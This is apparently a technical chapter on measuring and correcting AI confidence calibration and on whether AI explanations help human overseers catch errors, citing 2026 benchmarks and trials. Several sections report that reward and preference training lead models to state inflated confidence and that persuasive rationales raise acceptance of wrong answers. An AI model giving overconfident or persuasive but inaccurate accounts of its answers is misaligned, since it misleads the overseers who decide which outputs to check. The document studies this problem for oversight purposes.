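Suppose Model A gave 90% confidence to 100 outputs, of which 80 were right, and 60% confidence to another 100, of which 60 were right. The point for the 60% bin is on the diagonal, and the point for the 90% bin is ten percentage points below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the outputs:

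ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

For Model A, this is 0.5 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.05.

ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, also report average confidence minus accuracy, which is 75% − 70% = +5 percentage points for Model A. They warn that ECE depends on the choice of bins. For example, a model might give 100 outputs at 90% confidence, of which 80 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 70 are right. Separate bins give an ECE of 0.10, but a single wide bin gives zero because average confidence and accuracy are both 75%.

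The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each output's confidence *c* and its result *z*, which is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

Lower is better. Model A scores 0.205.

### Discrimination

A model that gives every output 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. But its scores don't help an overseer decide which outputs to check, because it lacks discrimination, the tendency to give right outputs higher confidence than wrong ones.

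The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Model A has 140 right outputs and 60 wrong ones, which makes 8,400 pairs. The right output has higher confidence in 3,200 pairs, and the two tie in 4,000, so the AUROC is (3,200 + 2,000) / 8,400 = 0.62.

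| | Model A (90% or 60%) | Model B (always 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| ECE | 0.05 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.205 | 0.210 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Errors among the 100 outputs an overseer would check first | 40 of 60 | About 30 of 60 |

Model B has the better expected calibration error (ECE), but Model A is more useful because its confidence scores better separate correct outputs from incorrect ones. Any organisation that accepts high-confidence outputs and sends the rest to people depends on this separation, called discrimination. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore reports AUROC, which measures discrimination, alongside ECE and the Brier score.

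The Brier score reflects both properties. When every output in a bin has the same confidence, it splits into three parts:

Brier score = Σ (n_b / n)(confidence_b − accuracy_b)² − Σ (n_b / n)(accuracy_b − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

where *a* is overall accuracy. The first part penalises poor calibration, and the second rewards bins that differ in accuracy. For Model A, the sum is 0.005 − 0.010 + 0.210 = 0.205. Replacing its 90% with 80% would remove the calibration penalty. Model B has no such easy repair, because no other number in place of 70% would separate its right outputs from its wrong ones.

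### How to get a score from a language model

A language model computes a number called a logit, z, for every possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

If the answer is a single token, such as "yes" or "B", its probability can serve as the confidence score. This works less well for longer answers, because multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of one exact wording. A model that splits its probability between "subdural bleed" and "subdural haematoma" can get a low score for a diagnosis it gives every time.

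The score also depends on where the software reads it. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions put to UK prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable set-ups. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but a rule that flagged outputs with a token probability below 0.99 would have sent 0.9% of them to human review under one set-up and 41.0% under another. In set-ups where the model wrote reasoning first, the software could read the probability at a token that came before the final answer. An organisation that copied the 0.99 threshold from another's system could therefore have forty times the review work it expected, or almost none.

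Many commercial models don't give customers token probabilities. A simpler method, which works with any model, is to ask it to state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. But that percentage is also generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that models learn from their training text how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often those people are right. Models also tend to choose round numbers. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues asked six chat models to predict people's lifespans, and the models gave round percentages 91% of the time. Round numbers produce many ties, which make it harder to rank outputs for checking.

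A model's activations may indicate its accuracy better than the percentage it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in the activations that tracked accuracy and was well calibrated. The direction associated with stated confidence was almost perpendicular to it, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction.

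Confidence scores can also come from a trained predictor of correctness. Developers give the model many questions with known answers, train a probe on the model's activations to predict which of its answers were right, and use the probe's probability as the confidence score for new answers.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap* adjusts the model's activations until the stated percentage matches the internal estimate, which lowered calibration error in every model tested. A hospital that only sends scans to a vendor cannot access the activations, but it could still train a predictor on what it can see, such as scan quality and the tool's output.

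The remaining method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten answers match, the confidence is 70%. Asking ten times costs ten times as much as asking once, and for free text someone or something must judge which answers mean the same. The method also fails when the model repeats the same mistake. In Yorke's experiment, all eight set-ups chose the same topic for about 900 questions, but the human coders chose a different topic for 191 of them. Counting agreement would have given all of those labels 100% confidence, when only 79% matched the human coding.

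### Correcting the scores afterwards

Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern neural networks were often badly overconfident and that a very simple correction, temperature scaling, worked well. It divides every logit by the same number *T* before computing the probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

A *T* above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Developers choose the *T* that gives the lowest log loss on cases kept out of training. Log loss is the average of −ln(probability given to the right answer). If Model A answers yes-or-no questions, the best *T* is about 1.54. This lowers its 90% confidence to about 81%, close to the true rate of 80%, but it also lowers its 60% confidence, which was already correct, to about 57%. ECE falls from 0.05 to about 0.02. The AUROC stays at 0.62 because the outputs remain in the same order.

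Someone who sees only a model's confidence percentages can correct them using records of how often its past outputs were right. For example, if outputs marked "90%" were right 80% of the time, a new "90%" can be read as 80%. The records have to be fairly large, because with only 100 outputs marked "90%", the 80% figure has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

### Training a model to give honest percentages

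Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out, this encourages a model to guess when it is uncertain, since a guess may earn the reward and saying it doesn't know can't.

The same reward distorts token probabilities. Suppose that for some type of question, answer X is right 60% of the time and answer Y is right the other 40%. If the model gives X with probability *p*, its expected reward is 0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.2*p*. This is highest when *p* is 1, so training pushes the probability of X towards 100%, even though X is right only 60% of the time. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) also predicts that a model trained on this reward will be overconfident.

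The remedy is a proper scoring rule, a penalty that is lowest on average when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. The Brier score is one. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model gives confidence *q*, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

which is smallest at *q* = *p*. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, the penalty is 0.24 at 60% confidence and 0.33 at 90%.

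*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced RLCR, a method that subtracts this penalty from the usual reward for a right answer. The model writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence. If the answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the expected reward with the Brier score is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The model maximises this by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's probability of being right as its confidence.

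Not every proper scoring rule has both effects. With log loss, an answer that is right 60% of the time earns an average reward of 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, even if the model states its confidence honestly. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero, so the model would get a higher reward by giving that instead. The RLCR proof therefore covers only a particular class of scoring rules.

Later work builds on the same idea. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning, and aims to improve calibration without a substantial loss of accuracy. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model trained for calibration expressed low confidence on most of its errors, and its reasoning was no less accurate than before. The paper concludes that the pretrained model already contained the uncertainty signal and that training made it better at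 turning that signal into a stated number. This conclusion fits the evidence from activations.

*Narrow Decision Models* notes that developers who know the right answer can train directly on the scoring rule instead of using reinforcement learning, which gives less noisy results. Reinforcement learning suits cases where developers learn only the outcome of the action taken. A bank, for example, learns whether the applicants it accepted repaid, but not whether those it refused would have.

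### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives an overseer a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For example, a hospital could use it to list the possible types of haemorrhage on a scan.

1. Collect *n* scans with known diagnoses that the developers did not use in training.
2. For each scan, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct type. A high score means the model did badly.
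3. Choose an acceptable error rate α, such as 0.10.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
5. For a new scan, list every type whose own score (1 minus its probability) is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 scans and α = 0.10, the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every type with a probability of at least 15%. A scan with probabilities of 55% for subdural, 25% for epidural, 12% for subarachnoid and 8% for intracerebral bleeding gets the set {subdural, epidural}. If the model instead gives subdural bleeding 96%, the set contains only subdural bleeding.

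The guarantee is

Pr(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

and it holds for any model, however badly calibrated. It requires only that the *n* known cases and the new one be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new scan's score is then equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among all the scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Random draws from one population of patients are exchangeable. If the known scans came from one scanner and the new scan comes from another, they generally are not, and the guarantee lapses.

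The guarantee still holds for a poor model, but the sets are long. If the probabilities carry no information, most sets will list nearly every type, and the radiologist learns almost nothing. For a yes-or-no question, the set {yes, no} always contains the correct answer but doesn't help anyone choose between the two.

The 90% is also an average over all cases. Suppose 600 of 1,000 scans get a set with one type, which is correct for 510 of them. The other 400 get longer sets, 390 of which contain the right type. Overall, 900 of the 1,000 sets contain the right type, which meets the guarantee. But the single-type sets, which a busy radiologist would be most inclined to accept, are right only 85% of the time. The hospital can get the same guarantee for a known group, such as post-operative patients, by running the procedure on that group alone. With α = 0.10 this takes at least nine past cases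 from the group, and in practice many more, because a threshold based on so few varies a lot depending on which cases are used.

### How well calibrated were leading models in 2026?

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, after publishing their analysis plan. Average stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists had already found in people. On the hardest version of the lifespan task, where the model had to predict a person's age at death to within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability of success was 9.6%. Reasoning models were better calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 on the whole lifespan task, compared with 0.150 for chat models.

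ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models, the newest from early 2026, on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some of these questions had answers that a model could only guess, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

| Model | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 |
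| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| Random guessing with 25% confidence | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time. If it had given that same figure for every answer, its score would have been worse, at 0.143, so its percentages did help to separate right answers from wrong ones. Five of the 15 models scored worse than random guessing, but a model can do that and still be perfectly calibrated. For example, a model that is right half the time and always gives 50% scores 0.25. No calibrated model can score above 0.25, however, so Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 shows that its percentages were badly wrong.

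The same leading models look far worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page reports calibration error as the square root of the average squared gap across bins, which gives large gaps more weight. Model A's error would be 7 points by this measure. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale's results from February 2026, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 45.9% of the time with a calibration error of 50 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 was right 34.4% of the time with an error of 46.

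Part of the difference comes from how the organisers built the test. They considered exact-answer questions only if several leading models had got them wrong, and selecting questions this way makes similar models look overconfident. FutureHouse, a research organisation, also estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. Marking right answers wrong makes models look more overconfident, but the answer key alone cannot explain errors of this size.

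Results on this test have improved. When it first came out, every model had a calibration error above 80 points and an accuracy below 10%. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported significantly lower calibration errors for those two models than for their predecessors. On Scale's list in December 2026, the most accurate model was right 54.8% of the time and had a calibration error of 39 points. The next two models were both about 46% accurate, but one had a calibration error of 20 points and the other 51. A buyer choosing between those two by accuracy alone could easily choose the worse-calibrated one.

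For the newest models, much of the published evidence concerns whether they decline to answer, which is a cruder signal than a percentage. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives zero for declining. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score, 67, with 79% of answers right, which implies that about 12% were wrong and 9% were partial answers or refusals. So when Fable 5.2 didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. For two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, that rate was only 4%.

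Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses the public questions from the same test. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. The card's section on factual hallucinations reports the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and refusals, but not whether answers the model is "80% sure" of are right 80% of the time. A hospital or bank that wants to use confidence percentages from a current model will have to test them on its own cases.

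Augenstein (2026) reports in *When Should I Trust This?* that people interpret AI confidence in diverse and ambiguous ways, so even a well-calibrated percentage may not mean the same thing to everyone who reads it.

### Why calibration breaks down

Whether a model is well calibrated depends on the population of cases as well as the model. Suppose a hospital calibrates its head CT tool in an emergency department where 30% of scans show a bleed, then starts using it in a clinic where 5% do. In the emergency department, the odds of a bleed are 3 to 7 for scans in general and 4 to 1 for scans the tool scores at 80%, so a score of 80% multiplies the odds by about 9.3. In the clinic, the starting odds are 1 to 19, and multiplying them by 9.3 gives a probability of about 33%, although the tool still reports 80%. This calculation assumes that bleeds look the same in both places. A different scanner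 could make the error larger by changing the evidence the tool relies on.

A correction fitted to one kind of case can make a model's stated confidence less accurate on another. Lowering every percentage would help on the hard questions in Michael and colleagues' study but hurt on the easy ones, where the models were already underconfident. The safety team therefore has to repeat the comparison whenever the cases, the prompt or the vendor's model changes.

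Averages can also hide a group of patients for whom the score is unreliable. Suppose the tool gives 80% confidence to its outputs on 1,000 scans, and 800 are right. If 900 of the scans are routine and the tool is right on 747 of them, its accuracy on routine scans is 83%. It is right on only 53 of the other 100, which are post-operative. The reliability diagram for all patients looks perfect, but the score overstates accuracy by 27 points on post-operative scans, where the tool is weakest. The team can find this by drawing a separate diagram for each group, if someone recorded which patients had had surgery.

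Preference training causes a different problem. Developers collect people's judgements of which answers are better, then train the model to produce answers that score well on those judgements, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The best policy under a common form of this training is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives answer X 60% and answer Y 40%, and these match how often each is right. If people rate X one point higher and β is 0.5, the new probability of X is 92%. X is still right only 60% of the time. The rating added nothing to the evidence for X, but it raised the token probability by half.

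ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite research in which preference training distorted models' internal probabilities, and they treat this as a reason to ask for percentages instead. The same training can distort percentages too. If raters prefer an answer that comes with "95% sure" to the same answer with "60% sure", the model will learn to write 95%.

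## Do explanations improve overseers' decisions?

An explanation usually accompanies an answer that the overseer would see anyway. For example, a loan officer sees that the model refused an applicant, then looks at the feature scores. To test whether the scores help, researchers have to compare officers who see both the answer and the scores with officers who see only the answer. A comparison with officers who have no AI makes explanations look much better, because it also counts the benefit of the answer.

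### Pooled results

Haag made both comparisons in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate experiments. It covers 33 studies from 27 papers, all on tasks where people choose between fixed options and researchers can count the right decisions. The effects are standardised mean differences:

effect = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) / standard deviation of accuracy

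The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary, and dividing by it puts results from different tasks on one scale. If accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, an effect of 0.52 means a gain of 5.2 percentage points.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers with explanations vs no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI answers with explanations vs AI answers only | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
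| Same, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Same, feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Same, similar cases | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Same, counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Most of the benefit of AI assistance seems to come from the AI's answers rather than its explanations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw both would outscore a randomly chosen unaided person about 64% of the time. They would outscore a randomly chosen person who saw only the answers about 53% of the time, when 50% would mean no difference.

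Even 0.09 may be too high, because the benefit was larger in studies with a higher risk of bias. Haag rated this risk for each study. It goes up if, for example, researchers don't describe how they assigned people to groups or if they drop participants afterwards. Explanations added 0.28 in the high-risk studies, 0.11 in the middle group and 0.05 in the low-risk studies. The last figure is not statistically significant, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Its interval rules out a large average benefit but not a small one.

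Feature attributions are the only type with a significant gain, but a direct test found no significant difference between the three types (p = 0.49), and their intervals overlap heavily. Based on these data, a designer has no good reason to expect better or worse decisions after switching from feature attributions to counterfactuals.

Haag pooled overall accuracy, so the result can't show whether people caught more errors. An explanation that makes people accept more right answers and more wrong ones could leave accuracy unchanged. Haag also grouped people who saw only the AI's answer with people who saw a confidence score as well. An earlier meta-analysis of nine papers, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), also found that explained AI advice improved performance, but no more than unexplained advice did.

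*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) bears on whether a person should be involved at all. It used 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers to compare people working with AI against the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. The combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations, although people with AI did better than people without it by 0.64.

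The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were more accurate, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people alone identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. An overseer's usual situation is closer to the hotel reviews, because the organisation expects the AI to perform better than the person.

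Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference in this analysis. This is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's, because the analysis partly compares different experiments, which also differed in their tasks and AI systems.

Explanations may help when people also learn the right answer after each case, an effect the overall average would not show. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and recorded whether participants received this feedback. Only 10 of the papers had any conditions that included it. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31. With both, they did better by 0.30, but the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, and the estimate rests on 24 effect sizes, compared with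 148 for explanations alone. None of the experiments had deliberately varied feedback, so something else about those studies may explain the difference.

### Accepting more right answers and more wrong ones

Early experiments on explanations often reported success. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that in nearly all of them the AI was far more accurate than the people it advised, and more accurate alone than those people were with its help. In one study of fake reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with explained AI advice 74.6%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people accept more of its answers raises their accuracy, even an explanation with no useful content.

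Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers, who judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), an American exam in logical reasoning. After screening, each condition had about 100 people. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted words or phrases for reviews and short written arguments for LSAT questions.

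On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and unaided people 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. Accuracy was 88% when people also saw LIME highlights for the AI's answer. Adding explanations to the confidence score didn't significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. Even review phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand didn't help significantly, so better explanations of the same kind would probably not have helped much.

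On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people did about 5% better on the AI's errors with an explanation than without one. But each set of 50 reviews contained only eight errors, so a few unusual reviews could account for the difference.

Written rationales had a similar effect in a setting closer to ordinary work. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 innovations. Some worked without AI, some received an AI recommendation, and others also received a written rationale. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendation, especially when it recommended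 rejecting an idea.

Both groups with AI screened better than the unaided group. Adding rationales to the recommendations made evaluators follow the AI more often but did not improve their decisions. Lane and colleagues also found some evidence that rationales led evaluators to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential. If that is right, it is a harmful kind of overreliance, because an organisation rarely finds out that an idea it rejected would have worked.

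The rationales may have been too persuasive. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* by varying the persuasiveness of the text. In the study, 320 online participants each judged 20 cases from one of two datasets, predicting either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the predictions. For each dataset, one group saw only the prediction, while the other groups also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

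Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the explanation conditions. Even a neutral explanation made people follow the AI more often than the prediction alone did. The increase was smaller and only marginally significant with persuasive text, and it tapered off with extremely persuasive text, perhaps because people found that text unconvincing.

A further breakdown that the researchers had not planned explains how people could follow a fairly accurate AI more often without becoming more accurate. Suppose an AI is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. If people accept five percentage points more of its right answers and five points more of its wrong ones, they gain 3.5 points of accuracy and lose 1.5, for a net gain of two. In the experiment, acceptance of wrong predictions rose as much as acceptance of right ones, and in some conditions more. That would leave little or no gain, and an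 experiment of this size could easily miss a gain of one or two points.

The share of people who beat the AI was 30.0% with the prediction alone, 31.2% with a neutral explanation, and 22.5% and 23.8% with the two kinds of persuasive explanation. These differences were not significant, but they are no evidence that more persuasive explanations make people better overseers.

### Explanations of a biased model

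One of the main arguments for explanations is that they will expose a faulty model. If a tool diagnoses pneumonia from an irrelevant part of a chest X-ray, a heatmap should show that. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this argument in a randomised trial with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023.

The clinicians reviewed written cases, with X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. They did two cases without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then did six cases with AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

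| Model | Change from baseline without heatmaps | Change from baseline with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, a difference that was not significant. The 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the true effect could be anything from slight harm to the recovery of nearly two thirds of the loss, but heatmaps almost certainly don't recover all of it. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour notes that a clinician has to understand an explanation before it can help.

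Two other medical studies had more encouraging results. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) found that explanations helped, but it included only cases where the AI's advice was correct, so an explanation that only made people more trusting would have helped just as much. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025), a study of radiology reports, is more relevant to catching errors. On tasks where people and the AI had both been wrong, people moved to the right answer after seeing the AI's explanation of its wrong answer. Overseers would want explanations to have this effect, but a layperson reading a radiology report is in a very different position from the radiologist who wrote it.

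Explanations might also help overseers notice discrimination. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin had an AI predict from online biographies whether people were teachers or professors, and participants could override its predictions. The explanations highlighted job-related words for some participants and gender-related words for others. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds*, participants who saw gender-related words highlighted were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI.

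Those extra overrides were no more accurate than the overrides of people who saw job-related words, and neither kind of explanation made people more accurate than no explanation. In signal detection terms, the gendered words made people more willing to override the AI but no better at telling which predictions were wrong. Participants who saw job-related words often assumed that the AI had no gender bias. A hiring manager could make the same mistake with an explanation that lists only an applicant's experience.

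### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Explanations clearly improved decisions in one recent experiment. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 27, 100 and 80 university students, all from science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The first two used visual puzzles in which students work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes, and the third used LSAT questions.

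In the first study, each student answered a puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their own answer after each. The explanation was either text written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or an occlusion heatmap for DCNet, a neural network trained on this kind of puzzle.

| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any AI | 37.0% | 3.66 |
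| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer raised students' accuracy but not their confidence. The explanation then raised only their confidence. Cohen and colleagues also looked at 206 cases in which a student had initially disagreed with the AI. In the 98 cases where the AI was wrong, students had 33 right answers both before and after the explanation. In the 108 where it was right, their right answers fell from 70 to 67. With 27 students, the study could have missed a modest effect, but it found no evidence that the explanations helped students notice the AI's mistakes.

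The second study divided 100 students into five groups of 20, and everyone attempted ten hard puzzles. One group had no AI. The other four each saw the AI's answer in a different form: alone, with a written explanation, with a heatmap, or with the AI's probability for each option. The researchers chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four in every group.

Accuracy was 24.6% without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% in the four groups with it. Those four groups didn't differ significantly, so the AI's answer again accounted for most or all of the benefit. Students who saw written explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities, but the test across all four groups with AI fell just short of significance (p = .055). The two groups also saw different errors, because Claude supplied the answers for one and DCNet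 for the other, and DCNet's errors may have been easier to spot.

The LSAT study had four groups of 20 students, who answered ten questions each. The researchers again chose questions so that six of the answers ChatGPT-5 supplied were right and four were wrong.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
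| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group, and they were the only group to exceed the AI's own accuracy of 60%. They accepted more of the AI's right answers and also corrected more of its wrong ones, while most of the other experiments did not find both improvements together. The expert explanations, which were taken from Bansal and colleagues' study, brought no significant gain in either study.

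ChatGPT-5's explanations raised final accuracy, as calculated by the formula, by 24 percentage points compared with the answer alone. Two thirds of the gain came from less underreliance, as people accepted more of the AI's right answers (0.6 × 26.7 = 16 points). The rest came from correcting more of its wrong ones (0.4 × 20 = 8 points). Even the best group left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

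The LSAT study can't establish complementary performance because it had no unaided group, and the students might have done as well without the AI. The evidence on error recovery comes from only four wrong answers, and another four might have been harder to catch. The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy and error recovery, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake. The gain in accuracy is more reliable than the error recovery result because separate comparisons between the groups support it.

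The contrast between the results on puzzles and on LSAT questions has no single explanation, because the studies differed in the task, the AI model, the quality of the explanations and how informative the probabilities were. Written explanations seem most likely to help when a reader can check the argument against the question. Marusich and colleagues' participants could not do this, because no argument can settle whether a particular student passed a course.

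### Do these results apply to working overseers?

Much of this evidence comes from online workers and students, but the medical studies don't support the idea that doctors benefit more from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first unaided, then with an AI's prediction, then with a heatmap as well. The prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding the heatmap raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. Because the heatmap came last, any benefit from looking at the scans again would have counted in its favour.

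Rationales also influenced innovation screeners' subjective judgements at every level of expertise, according to an earlier report, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024). Training may not be enough to prevent this. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes a trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers. Those whose AI gave flawed advice on three of six cases averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for those whose AI gave accurate advice throughout. In one case, the AI supported a wrong diagnosis with a test result that the physicians had never received.

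That trial didn't compare advice with and without explanations, so it shows only that trained professionals are also vulnerable to bad advice. But given this trial, Jabbour's trial and the neurosurgeons' results, the use of lay participants is a weak reason to dismiss the findings on heatmaps. It is a stronger objection to the one clear success, Cohen and colleagues' LSAT result, which nobody has repeated with professionals judging cases from their own field.

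The tasks were also artificial and short. Participants who judged reviews for Bansal and colleagues spent about 13 minutes on the experiment, and most of Marusich and colleagues' participants finished within 20. A loan officer who uses the same tool for months might learn which explanations tend to accompany its mistakes. The results Berger and colleagues collected are consistent with that possibility, although Bansal's and Marusich's teams both told participants the right answer after every case and still found no gain from explanations. A few minutes of feedback is evidently not enough, but these experiments don't show whether months of it would be.

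The innovation screening experiment partly answers this objection, because it was run in the field and still found more compliance without better decisions. But all of these experiments concern single outputs, so they don't show whether explanations help a safety team find patterns across many cases. People using LIME this way once found that a text classifier relied on irrelevant words.

The AIs' error rates are a bigger problem for applying these numbers. Cohen and colleagues' AI was wrong on 40% of the items, and half of the AI-assisted cases in Jabbour's trial used the biased model. Few organisations would knowingly deploy tools that bad. If the AI had been 90% accurate and the LSAT students had accepted right answers and corrected wrong ones at the same rates as in the study, their final accuracy would have been 59% with the answer alone and 85% with ChatGPT-5's explanations. The explanations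 would still have helped, but the students would have been less accurate than the AI alone. With explanations, the students and AI together would beat the AI alone only if its accuracy were below about 81%.

The formula is only a rough guide, because people would probably accept more answers from a better AI. The separate rates at which people accept right and wrong outputs are still more useful to an organisation than the final accuracy, because it can put them into the formula with its own tool's accuracy. With a highly accurate AI, explanations that make people accept more outputs, right or wrong, will raise the accuracy of decisions, so a hospital could report better decisions while its radiologists caught fewer of the tool's mistakes.

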